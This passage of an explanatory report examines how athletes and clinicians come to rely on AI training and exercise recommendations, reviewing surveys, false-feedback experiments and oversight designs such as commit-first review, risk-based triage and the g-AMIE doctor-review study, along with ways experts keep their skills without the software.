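| Dependence on AI recommendations | I usually put the AI's recommendations first when I decide whether to adjust my training | 3.18 |
| Outsourcing of bodily signals | I would rather let the AI decide whether I am fatigued | 3.11 |
| Weaker sense of self-regulation | I am less and less sure that my own judgements are reliable | 3.04 |
| Hesitation | Even when I feel unwell, I wait for the system or data before I decide whether to change my training | 2.97 |
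| Lower confidence | I increasingly doubt that I can assess my training status by myself | 2.93 |

The averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the typical athlete did not leave everything to the software. But athletes who relied more on AI recommendations also tended to let the system interpret their fatigue, pain and recovery. The correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one score therefore account statistically for about a third of the differences in the other (0.57 squared is 0.32).

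Chen then estimated a chain that runs through the table from top to bottom. Each coefficient shows how much higher the next score was, in standard deviations, when the previous one was a standard deviation higher and the other measured factors were equal. The four links were 0.56, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44, and multiplying them gives the association along the whole chain:

0.56 × 0.39 × 0.53 × 0.44 ≈ 0.05

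The effect through the whole chain was statistically significant but tiny (0.052, 95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.079). This corresponds to about 0.04 points less confidence on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of additional dependence. The simple correlation between dependence and lower confidence, which is not limited to the chain, was 0.22. The strong first link matters more to a coach than the chain's small overall effect, because an athlete can remain confident and still report the app's opinion as her own.

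The first link was slightly stronger in sports dominated by physical load, such as rowing, swimming, cycling and athletics (0.59), than in sports dominated by skill, such as gymnastics, badminton and football (0.53). Chen suggests this is because heart rate and power measure more of what matters in rowing than in gymnastics, where athletes also need a feel for the movement. This is plausible, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043), and Chen calls it preliminary.

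### What the survey cannot show

The athletes answered the survey only once, so it can't show what caused what. Dependence on AI might weaken an athlete's confidence, or an athlete who lacks confidence might rely on AI for reassurance. Chen's model includes every path between the five scores, so it would fit the data equally well with the order reversed. Han and Fan checked this in their own survey of 357 athletes, and the reversed chain fitted exactly as well as the one they had proposed.

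Their survey also had a more hopeful result. Athletes who found their device's feedback clear and useful reported managing their training more actively, such as by discussing the data with a coach or reducing the load when it had been rising for days. The two surveys are compatible, since an athlete can use a device to inform her own judgement or to replace it.

Chen wrote or adapted the statements for this study, and some are very similar. One statement about dependence is that the athlete would struggle to assess their training status without AI, and one about confidence is that they could not plan training confidently without it. Statistical tests distinguished the five scores, but similar wording may still have inflated some of the correlations.

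Chen also did not measure any loss of skill. Words such as "increasingly" rely on athletes' memory of a change, and nobody had tested them before they started using AI. Studies of skill loss in professionals did measure performance, by counting the polyps that doctors found. In an equivalent study of athletes, researchers would hide the athletes' watches, ask them to rate their effort at several speeds, compare the ratings with laboratory measurements, and repeat the test after the athletes had used the software for a year.

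### False scores and real feelings

Experiments give better evidence that a device can change what an athlete reports. In *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables “Unproductive”?*, Carnes (2026) asked 19 recreational runners to each run three 5 km time trials. Before each trial, the runners were led to believe that a fake prototype device was analysing them. It gave no verdict before one trial, a scripted good verdict on their recovery and readiness before another, and a scripted bad verdict before the remaining one.

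| | Good verdict | Bad verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort at the second kilometre (scale of 6 to 20) | 13.8 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Time for the fourth kilometre | 337 seconds | 342 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Runners' rating of their performance (mm along a line) | 85.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 |

The runners felt readier after the good verdict than after the bad one, and they later thought they had run better, but their times for the whole 5 km did not differ significantly. A coach who asked how the run had gone would have heard a noticeably better report after the good verdict, even though the runners had performed much the same.

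The study was small, tested single verdicts rather than years of morning scores, and found a difference in effort of less than one point. Still, a falsely good verdict is more worrying than a falsely bad one, because a tired runner who finds the early kilometres easier has less reason to slow down or tell anyone.

Feedback about the heart can also change how much pain people feel. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* (Parrotta, Bach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people listened for a minute to what was supposedly their own heartbeat and then received an electric shock. Identical shocks hurt more after a falsely fast heartbeat than after a falsely slow one, by a little over half a standard deviation. The effect was much weaker in a second group, who heard tones unrelated to the heart.

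A falsely slow heartbeat did not reliably dull the pain compared with an accurate one. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern in a cycling experiment by Iodice and colleagues, where a falsely fast heart rate made the work feel harder but a falsely slow one did not make it feel easier. This is mildly reassuring, since hiding pain or effort is usually more dangerous than exaggerating it. However, Carnes's runners reported less effort after good news, so a recovery score may reassure people in a way the sound of a heartbeat cannot.

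People also differ in how easily outside information sways them. Mouatt and colleagues, in *What I see and what I feel* (2023), had 20 people cycle through virtual hills while the real resistance stayed the same. According to the 2026 review, the hills' effect on perceived effort depended on how well each rider could detect signals from their own body.

False feedback does not always have an effect. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) randomly gave 54 healthy sleepers a good or a poor sleep score that had nothing to do with how they had slept. The poor score did not make their minds more active at bedtime or make them think they had slept worse. This was a pilot study, and people who already sleep badly might react differently.

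### When the athlete is wrong

Athletes misjudge themselves even without software. A runner who wants to keep her place in the team may describe a shin injury as stiffness and train through it. If her app shows that she is landing more and more heavily on the other leg, the coach has a reason to ask about her shin again, and she may find the chart harder to dismiss than a worried question.

For *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* (2026), Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker interviewed 17 regular exercisers who wore an Oura ring or a Whoop band, both of which score recovery. Some described the score as a safeguard against overexertion, and one felt "more in tune" with their body after using it. Another trusted their own sense of tiredness but expected to feel lost without the score. These impressions come from people who had chosen to keep wearing the device, and someone misled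 by their score might not know it.

Some evidence suggests that truthful feedback changes behaviour. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, one group of workers slept longer after receiving alerts that they had slept too little. A second group, whose habits were healthier to begin with, showed no effect. Many athletes may ignore their data. When Carnes surveyed 210 runners, 47% regularly monitored heart rate variability (the small changes in time between heartbeats that many recovery scores use), but only 20% reported adjusting their training because of it.

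The athletes who most need to exercise less may not do so when they see their data. *Treatment Considerations for Compulsive Exercise in High-Performance Athletes with an Eating Disorder* warns that step or calorie targets may drive some of these athletes to exercise more and override their own signs of poor recovery. A coach who knows about the disorder should probably switch those targets off.

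### Self-assessment before the score

Chen proposes a routine of "self-assessment first, AI review second". Before training, athletes rate their fatigue, pain, recovery, mental readiness and confidence, for example from 1 to 10. They then look at the AI's recommendation, note any disagreement and explain their view to the coach, who considers both the athlete's view and the recommendation before making a judgement. Experts can also form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, which is called commit-first review.

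Suppose a 19-year-old rower has a hard interval session scheduled for the morning. Before opening her training app, she rates her fatigue 7 and her pain 4, and notes that her left ribs hurt when she breathes in deeply. The app then shows that she is 84% recovered and recommends the full session. It tracks her sleep and heart rate, which a sore rib may not affect. Her coach asks about the disagreement, replaces the rowing with easy cycling that doesn't hurt, and sends her to the physiotherapist. If she had seen the 84% first, she might have rated her pain 2 and not mentioned the rib.

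Chen also suggests a log with three columns, which the coach and athlete review each week. The rower's might read:

| | Bodily signals | AI feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Fatigue 7, rib pain 4 | 84% recovered, full session | Cycled instead, rib still sore on Wednesday |
| Friday | Fatigue 3, no pain | 48% recovered, reduce the load | Rowed as planned, slowed badly halfway, had a cold on Saturday |

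Her judgement was better than the app's on Tuesday but worse on Friday. After a few months, she might learn from the log which of her feelings to take more seriously and which of the app's warnings to heed.

The last column needs care because when the coach cancels a session, nobody learns how it would have gone. Carnes's experiment also suggests that a good score can improve an athlete's opinion of her own performance, so the log should include split times as well as her impressions. The first column depends on the athlete's honesty, and a rower may hide pain from a coach who selects the crew. She also has to turn off the app's notifications, or she may see her score before she is out of bed.

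Chen also recommends withholding AI feedback during some low-risk sessions and comparing it with the athlete's impressions afterwards, but not during heavy training or when the risk of injury is high. This may have little effect on performance. In *Effects of Visual Feedback Availability on Aerobic Performance and Pacing Strategy* (2026), 22 recreational runners averaged 24.3 minutes for 5 km with full feedback and 24.8 minutes with none, but the difference was not significant.

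The whole routine is untested. Chen derived it from theory and a survey, neither of which shows that writing down a score first makes athletes better judges of their bodies or prevents injuries. It is easy enough to try, and a sports organisation could test it by randomly assigning squads to rate themselves either before or after seeing the app's score.

Patients might benefit from rating themselves in private too. Rajpura and Meena showed three stroke survivors a video in which a doctor praised a patient's progress but a machine scored it at 58 out of 100. Two sided with the doctor and one with the machine. But a doctor was running the session, and he remarked that they would have chosen the machine if he had not been there.

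The man on the beta-blocker could rate his breathlessness at the end of each street before he looks at his watch, and show the physiotherapist both numbers at his next appointment. But if he feels chest pain or dizziness, he should stop at once, whatever the watch shows.

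## How can the work be arranged so that experts intervene when they should?

A rower who writes down how tired she feels before opening her training app forms her opinion independently of the app. A physiotherapist can likewise record her own judgment before she reads an AI's exercise plan, and her clinic can build this step into its software. The clinic also decides which plans she reviews, whether the AI may advise patients before she has seen their answers, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the AI.

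### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

In commit-first review, the expert records a judgement before seeing the AI's. Suppose the software gives the physiotherapist the age, diagnosis and referral letter of the man on the beta-blocker, with an empty box for his upper heart-rate limit. To fill in the box properly, she has to open the letter, which says he takes the drug. She enters 104. The software then shows its figure of 128 and prompts her to resolve the difference. If she had seen 128 first, she would have had little reason to open the letter.

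The procedure works only if she forms her judgement independently of the software. If she skips the letter and, like the software, subtracts his age from 220 and takes 80% of the result, she will also enter 128, and the match will seem to confirm the error.

Commit-first review is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think at the moment they decide. Mitchell and colleagues list others: software can hide the AI's advice until the expert asks for it, prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind, or pause until she has verified an important step.

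Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A clinic that chose its software based on staff preference might therefore choose the least safe version. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

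In some experiments, health professionals also answered before they saw the AI's advice, although the researchers were not testing that order. Lee and Chew did this with stroke therapists, and Festor and colleagues did it with intensive-care doctors, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order helped. Some of the therapists still abandoned correct ratings, so recording an answer does not guarantee that people will stick to it.

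A clinic could ask for a reason whenever a physiotherapist changes her own figure to match the AI's. Most software prompts her for one only when she rejects the AI's advice.

The main drawback is the time required. If an independent judgement takes three minutes, 200 plans a week would take ten hours. It makes more sense to ask for one or two decisive figures, such as the heart-rate limit, and only for patients whom a wrong figure could seriously harm. Staff who dislike the extra step may also avoid it by typing 100 for everybody, though a manager could notice this.

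### A physiotherapist and 72 rehabilitation decisions

In *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues (2026) used a commit-first procedure to evaluate rehabilitation software that selects computer games for people recovering arm movement after a stroke. The player holds a grip controller and reaches for targets on a screen. After a session, the software uses data on the current game and its difficulty, how well the player moved and scored, and whether performance is improving. It then recommends keeping the game, switching to a similar one, progressing to a harder type or going back to an easier type.

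The software learned to choose by treating simulated patients. It gained 50 points when a patient's performance was improving and lost 150 when a patient did badly at high difficulty, so it learned to avoid overloading people.

One physiotherapist then reviewed 72 cases. Half were real sessions, which the physiotherapist watched on video, and half were artificial cases with computer-generated results. The physiotherapist chose one of the four actions for each case, saw the software's choice and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed in 63 cases:

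63 ÷ 72 = 87.5%

This is well above chance for four options, but it is weak evidence of the software's safety. The physiotherapist had helped set the priorities behind the points, so the software was partly reproducing the physiotherapist's own preferences. The real sessions came from three healthy adults, not stroke patients. The physiotherapist also gave the final verdict after seeing the software's choice, so the 63 may include cases where the two initially disagreed.

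Only one physiotherapist reviewed the cases, so it is unclear whether others would agree as often. Even if the 72 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 93%, and it would not account for differences between reviewers. Versions of the software trained from different random starting points disagreed with one another in 18% of possible situations.

The study also does not show who was right in the nine disagreements, because no patient followed either recommendation. It tested the software rather than commit-first review. To test that procedure, researchers would need a second group of physiotherapists who saw the software's choice first, and some cases in which that choice was wrong.

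The method is still useful to a clinic considering new software. Unlike an approval rate, a record of the physiotherapist's own choices shows how often she would have done the same thing without the software.

### Sorting plans by risk

A clinic can give its experts more time for each plan by sending them fewer plans. Pan and colleagues suggest that services define three levels of response before they launch: release a recommendation with standard safeguards, have a professional confirm it, or escalate it or refer the patient. They do not classify the patients below, but their conditions for safety-relevant advice suggest this arrangement:

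| Recommendation | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk walks for a healthy 60-year-old | Release | He gets the plan at once, with a cap on progression and instructions on when to stop |
| First run after knee surgery | Confirm | A physiotherapist examines the knee and approves or changes the plan |
| Heart-rate zone for a man with heart disease who takes a beta-blocker and has had no exercise test | Refer | The app sets no zone until he has had a supervised test on his usual medication |

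The level of oversight should be set for each recommendation rather than for each person. Once the exercise test has given the man a safe limit, a physiotherapist could confirm his later changes without another referral. The runner would need more oversight if her knee became swollen and hot. Pan and colleagues give the example of an older adult with high blood pressure whose reading one morning is above the service's threshold. The app should offer a gentler session, explain why, and direct the person to a clinician if warning symptoms appear.

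Pan and colleagues say that their framework still needs testing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for selective review. In its workshops, 12 people with marking experience, in four groups, were asked to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. All four groups then preferred to concentrate on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks. The workshops recorded what reviewers thought of each approach but did not measure how many errors it caught.

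The danger is that the software will sort a plan wrongly. If the man's app has no record of his beta-blocker or his heart disease, it will treat him as a healthy 60-year-old and release the plan, and the physiotherapist will never see it. The share of unsafe plans that she stops is therefore:

s × d

where s is the share of unsafe plans that the software sends to her and d is the share of those that she catches. Suppose she used to review 200 plans a week in four hours and caught 45% of the unsafe ones. The software now sends her only 50, which gives her almost five minutes for each, and her catch rate rises to 83%. If those 50 include 7 of the 10 unsafe plans, she stops more than before:

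0.70 × 0.83 = 0.58

If they include only 5 of the 10, she stops slightly fewer than when she rushed through everything:

0.50 × 0.83 = 0.42

These figures are invented, but they show that sorting can do harm even when the reviewer becomes much better at her job.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks and changes the system. It also describes compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The physiotherapist with a queue provides real-time oversight, so she can't be responsible for plans that never enter it, such as the man's. The clinic has to assign somebody else, or her at another time, to check what the software released.

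The clinic could search its records for patients who take heart medication and see whether any of them received a plan without review. This would be quicker than random checks, which would find such patients as slowly as they find bad reviewers.

If the drug is not in the records either, only the patient can supply the information. The app should ask everyone about heart disease and medication, and release a plan only after a clear "no" to both. A blank answer or "not sure" should send the plan to the physiotherapist. This would delay plans for some healthy people and lengthen her queue. If 30 of the 150 people were unsure, she would have 80 plans to review and three minutes for each. That seems reasonable to protect heart patients, though a service with mostly young and healthy users might find it hard to accept.

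### Letting the AI ask but not advise

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by Google's researchers of g-AMIE, a chatbot that questions patients but leaves the advice to a doctor. It asks about symptoms, medical history and medication, then asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. At the end, it summarises what it has learned and invites the patient to correct mistakes. A second program checks each message before the patient sees it and tries to remove any individual diagnosis or recommendation.

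g-AMIE then writes a note for the doctor, with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a proposed plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can read the whole conversation, edit the note and the draft, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. This keeps a human in the loop, but the doctor does not have to be present for the conversation.

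In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the same scenario by text with g-AMIE, with a less experienced primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, two professions that often work under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving individual advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them, and a separate group of doctors rated the results.

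| | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

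The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, which fits the finding that reviewers find it harder to improve good advice than poor advice. The pattern was weaker for treatment plans, which are closer to exercise prescription than diagnoses are. In all three groups, the edits often directed patients to more urgent care, so the reviewers may have been more useful for safety than for diagnosis.

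Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians, who are used to giving advice as they talk. Because the patients were actors, the study also could not show whether anyone's health would have improved.

A physiotherapy clinic could use the same arrangement. A chatbot would ask the man about his heart, his medication and how he feels on stairs, and the physiotherapist would set the intensity. But she would depend on the chatbot to ask the right questions. g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs that the examiners considered important, though the two human groups covered even fewer (40% and 52%). A clinic should therefore give the chatbot a list of questions that it must ask, with medication near the top.

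The note contains the AI's proposed plan, so it could also influence her too early. The clinic could show her the patient's answers first, and the plan only after she has entered her own limit. This would combine g-AMIE's approach with commit-first review, but Vedadi and colleagues did not test the combination.

This also has a drawback for patients, who have to wait for advice. The wait is acceptable when someone wants a new walking programme but not when they mention chest pain during the conversation. The rule against individual advice needs an exception so that the AI tells such a patient to call an ambulance immediately.

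### Time, authority and colleagues

All these measures fail if the physiotherapist has too little time to use them. Gaube and colleagues treat review time and clear responsibilities as parts of the design of oversight. A clinic can protect review time with a caseload limit, which works only if managers don't ask for extra reviews. If a careful review takes 12 minutes and the physiotherapist has four hours a week set aside for reviews, she reviews 20 plans, and any others wait until the following week or go to a colleague.

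The time could come from the hours the AI saves, but managers may have other plans for them. At the cancer centres Ehsan and colleagues studied, an administrator said the board wanted a 20% increase in productivity. In workshops, staff proposed reserving the saved time for peer review and planning by hand, but the study did not test whether this led to better treatment plans.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's output should oversee it. They draw on research into automation and human attention but have no new data on how well these measures work. The rule about benefits is the easiest to defend, and it would stop a clinic from paying its physiotherapist for each approval.

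Reviewers also need to know what to check. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, one participant slipped back into marking because the page looked like the exams they used to mark. Two groups designed screens without accept or reject buttons for individual answers, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to redo the AI's work. Heart patients' plans need individual approval, so a clinic can't copy this design for them. But it can tell the physiotherapist that she is responsible for intensity, progression and reasons to avoid an exercise, and that she can ignore clumsy wording.

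The work can be unpleasant as well as unclear. Participants described feeling bored, tired or useless. One felt bad about lowering students' marks, while another was more satisfied because they looked for students the AI had marked too harshly. Similarly, a physiotherapist might dislike cutting back a keen patient's plan. If the clinic also asks her to look for plans that are too cautious, she will sometimes have good news to give, and those patients will benefit more from their exercise.

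An expert who finds a problem in the AI's advice needs a screen that lets her fix it. Ten doctors helped design the screen used in the g-AMIE study, which let reviewers edit nearly everything and ask for a follow-up instead of choosing between approval and rejection. For exercise, a physiotherapist also needs a button that pauses the plan on the patient's watch while she makes changes.

Experts must be able to override the software without being punished for it. As one administrator told Ehsan and colleagues, "If I'm responsible when AI fails, I need veto power without retaliation." NaviHealth's 1% target discouraged overrides. A clinic can leave override rates out of appraisals and ask for a one-line reason for approvals as well as overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no easier than disagreeing.

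Software can also let experts see one another's overrides. Ehsan and colleagues added a display to the radiotherapy software that showed who had changed a plan, what they changed, when and why. The reasons often included facts that the AI did not have, such as a visa problem that limited a foreign patient's choice of treatment. In a physiotherapy clinic, an entry might read "lowered heart-rate limit to 104, takes a beta-blocker". A colleague who saw it might then check what medication the next heart patient takes.

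Staff said the display helped them avoid following the AI blindly. One radiation oncologist said it stopped them from taking the AI's word "as gospel". These reports from people who used it at work are encouraging, but the researchers had no comparison group without the display and did not measure whether staff caught more errors. Staff had also asked for something like it, so they may have judged it more kindly.

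The display records each person's decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that data collected to support oversight can end up in performance evaluations. To guard against this, Ehsan and colleagues let only clinicians see the log, allowed them to hide their names and kept the data separate from performance measures. In a clinic with two physiotherapists, hiding names would achieve nothing, so the promise not to use the log in appraisals matters more.

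Colleagues can also spread mistakes. If a senior physiotherapist is too cautious and lowers everyone's limit, the others may copy her. The cancer specialists thought their habit of challenging one another protected them well enough against this. A newly qualified physiotherapist who works with the clinic's owner may find it harder to object.

### A workflow for a small clinic

Consider a clinic with two physiotherapists that uses an AI to draft exercise plans for about 40 new patients a week. It could combine the measures like this:

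| Step | What the clinic does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | A chatbot asks every patient a fixed list of questions about symptoms, diagnoses and medication, and gives no individual advice except to seek urgent help | Tested in simulated medical consultations, not for exercise |
| 2. Sort | Software releases low-risk plans and sends the rest, including any with missing answers, to a physiotherapist | Untested |
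| 3. Commit | The physiotherapist reads the answers and enters the decisive figure before she sees the AI's plan | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in an experiment, but not one with physiotherapists |
| 4. Decide | She releases or edits the plan, sees the patient or refers them | Tested in the g-AMIE study, where edits rarely improved diagnoses |
| 5. Share | She gives a one-line reason that her colleague can read | Favourable reports from cancer specialists, with no comparison group |
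| 6. Check | Her colleague searches the released plans for mistakes in sorting and adds a few seeded errors to her queue | Untested as part of this workflow |

If 20 of the 40 plans need a physiotherapist, and each takes 12 minutes, the clinic has to reserve four hours a week for steps 3 to 5, plus perhaps another hour for step 6. It also needs a rule that plans wait when those hours run out.

The man on the beta-blocker would tell the chatbot that he has heart disease and takes a tablet whose name he can't remember. Either answer would stop the software from releasing his plan. The physiotherapist would telephone his doctor, learn about the drug and refer him for an exercise test. After seeing the result, she would enter a heart-rate limit of 104 beats per minute before the AI's figure of 128 appeared, then reject the higher figure and record why. If she were tired and accepted 128, her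 colleague might see the reason she gave and question it, but this would protect the man only if it happened before his first walk.

A clinic that can't adopt the whole workflow should start with the medication question and the rule that a missing answer stops the plan. Both take little effort and don't depend on anyone staying alert. Commit-first review, in which physiotherapists record their own judgment before seeing the AI's plan, takes more staff effort, so the clinic should test whether it is worth it. Using cases with deliberately planted errors, it could show the AI's plan first in half and hide it until the physiotherapists have recorded their judgment in the other half, then compare how many errors they catch.

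## How can experts keep the ability to work without the system?

Commit-first review gives an expert practice only in the decisions it requires. If the clinic's software requires the physiotherapist to enter only a heart-rate limit, she may keep setting limits well but forget how to build a 12-week programme around one. To keep her other skills, she has to learn them properly as a student and continue using them after the clinic adopts the software.

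### Core skills first, or AI from the start?

One proposal is to keep AI away from students until they can do the core tasks alone. A physiotherapy student would have to take a history, judge how hard a patient is working and write a safe progression before using software for any of these. This is meant to prevent never-skilling. Natali and colleagues explain that trainees become experts by working through gradually harder cases, and they cite a review which found that procedural skills declined markedly when trainees had less hands-on training. CHEST Physician similarly argues that reasoning skills and basic knowledge are vital in lung and intensive-care medicine, where patients are often very ill.

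The opposing argument is that trainees should use AI early, under supervision. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, warns that when teachers don't demonstrate AI use, trainee doctors do it "badly — and privately". A ban is hard to enforce when students have chatbots on their phones. Graduates who have never used a chatbot under supervision may also first encounter its mistakes while treating a real patient.

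A school could satisfy both sides by deciding, skill by skill, when students start using software. A student who has shown that she can set exercise intensity unaided could start using software for that, but still have to judge without it whether a knee is ready for running. Nobody knows when it is best to introduce the software. Sánchez lists the effect of early AI access on trainees' reasoning as a question for a future randomised trial.

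### A trial with 40 physiotherapy students

Ergezen Sahin, Aras Bayram and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of artificial intelligence based physiotherapy educational approach in developing clinical reasoning*, tested supervised use of ChatGPT with second-year students in Turkey and Spain. All the students had the same lecture on chronic low back pain and watched the same demonstration of hands-on techniques. The researchers then randomly assigned 20 to work on cases with ChatGPT and 20 to do so with an instructor and textbooks. The ChatGPT group learned to write prompts and question the answers. They spent a week building a case and a treatment plan, which an instructor reviewed. Thirty-five students completed the study.

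| Average knowledge score out of 100 | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lecture | 57.6 | 46.8 |
| After the lecture | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Two weeks later | 81.8 | 69.4 |

Over the whole course, the two groups gained almost the same amount, 24.2 points for the ChatGPT group and 22.6 for the other. The ChatGPT group finished 12.4 points ahead, but it had started 10.8 points ahead. After the lecture, when the groups began to study differently, the ChatGPT group gained 17.6 points and the other group 8.8. However, the ChatGPT group had learned only half as much from the lecture, so some of its later gain may have been catching up.

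The knowledge test is also weak evidence of whether students can treat patients. To assess that, an assessor who did not know which group each student was in rated their interviewing, physical examination and clinical judgement. The ChatGPT group scored higher on average (38.0 against 31.3), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.236). Supervised use therefore did no detectable harm to clinical skill, though a failure to develop skills in the first place (never-skilling) would take much longer than two weeks to appear.

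### Teaching with the AI's answer on the table

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, gives supervisors a method for turning a trainee's use of AI into a lesson. Its name, DEFT-AI, stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. UCSF's course description, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, presents it as a way to supervise both the learner's thinking and the use of AI.

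In this invented example, a student brings her supervisor a chatbot's walking plan for the man on the beta-blocker. The plan uses the usual heart-rate zone of 112 to 128 beats a minute. The steps below follow Ochsner.

| Step | What the supervisor does | What happens with the walking plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asks for the student's own reasoning and her prompts | Her prompt gave his age and heart disease but no medication |
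| Evidence | Asks what supports the answer and what counts against it | She opens the referral letter and finds the beta-blocker |
| Feedback | Asks where she and the AI differed, and who was right | She had noticed that he was breathless at 105 but trusted the zone |
| Teaching | Names the skill she needs | She practises setting intensity by breathlessness and perceived exertion |
| AI recommendation | Advises her on safe use next time | She will judge his effort first and include his medication in any prompt |

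AAAAI (2026), the American professional society for allergists, recommends the method to its teachers and suggests they begin by asking the learner to "think out loud". This is sensible because a supervisor who sees only the finished plan cannot tell the learner's reasoning from the chatbot's. The method is a proposal based on more than 70 earlier publications, according to Medical Brief, and not on a trial. It needs a supervisor who can still do the task, and Natali and colleagues point out that senior doctors who have relied on AI for years may be less able to teach that task.

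Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI, centaur and cyborg. A centaur divides the work with the AI, for example by letting software calculate training volume while she chooses the exercises. A cyborg goes back and forth with the AI throughout the task. A student who works as a centaur at least practises the parts she keeps, so her teacher should decide which parts she keeps.

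Whatever method a school uses, it should hold the final examination without AI, because coursework done with a chatbot cannot show whether students are competent without it. OnlineMedEd, a company that sells medical courses, reports that a 2026 framework in Nature Medicine calls apparent competence that disappears when the AI is removed "false proficiency".

### Introducing therapists to a new system

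A qualified physiotherapist already has the core skills, but she does not know where her clinic's new software fails. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tested an introduction to such software based on examples. They used the same task as Lee and Chew's earlier experiment, in which therapists rated how well stroke patients raised a hand to the mouth.

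By default, the introduction showed the five past patients whose movements most resembled the new patient's. For each one, therapists could see an image, the patient's condition, how well the AI had done and how much human therapists had agreed. Ten therapists interviewed beforehand had asked for this kind of information so they could briefly check the AI's answers before trusting it.

Ten occupational therapists and six physiotherapists then used the system with and without the introduction, in random order. Both versions included a chart of the measurements behind the AI's rating. Each therapist rated eight cases per version, and the AI was wrong about four of them.

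| | Without the introduction | With the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (F1) after right advice | +4 points | +1 point |
| Change in accuracy (F1) after wrong advice | −11 points | −7 points |
| Right decisions | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Average time per decision | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |

Wrong advice did less damage after the introduction, but right advice also helped less. The overall gain in right decisions was 0.7 percentage points, or about one decision in 128. The paper's discussion gives the gain as 2.7 points, which does not match its results table. Before they saw any advice, the therapists were already more accurate on the wrong-advice cases in the version with the introduction (86 points against 79), so easier cases or chance may explain some of the difference. Some participants found the interactive display confusing.

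The study only weakly supports this particular display, but the idea is easy to try and the therapists worked faster. A clinic could improve on it by choosing examples that show where the system fails. Before using the walking app, the physiotherapist could compare its heart-rate zones for ten former patients with their exercise test results. If four of them took beta-blockers and the zones were too high for all four, she would learn that the app may not account for these drugs, which a general course in AI literacy might never mention.

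The clinic should also test her unaided performance at this point, because it can't get a baseline once she starts using the software.

### What regulators ask of pilots and reactor operators

Experts who already use a system can keep practising without it, and the United States has tried to get pilots to do so. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, in response to an increase in manual handling errors. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and could not readily determine how often they flew manually.

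The binding rule is narrower and requires an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This guarantees some recent practice, but the autopilot can do most of the flying in between.

Nuclear regulators require more of reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

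None of this shows that compulsory practice preserves skill. Pilots who have flown recently handle aircraft better in tests, but nobody appears to have compared pilots under a practice rule with similar pilots without one. The audit's lesson for clinics is that managers who encourage physiotherapists to write plans without software won't know whether anything has changed unless they record how often it happens.

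Some exercise professionals may regularly practise without AI even if no rule requires it. *Human-AI Co-Performance in Fitness Education* (Huang and Poon, 2025) followed one Pilates instructor for a year while she explored GPT-4 as a planning aid. She did not use it during class. When GPT-4 suggested teaching a breathing technique with students lying down, she had them stand instead, because she knew from experience that they forgot the technique when they got up. The study did not test her skills, but an instructor who works this way still observes, touches and corrects people every day, while getting less practice in planning classes.

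### How much skill should a clinic keep in reserve?

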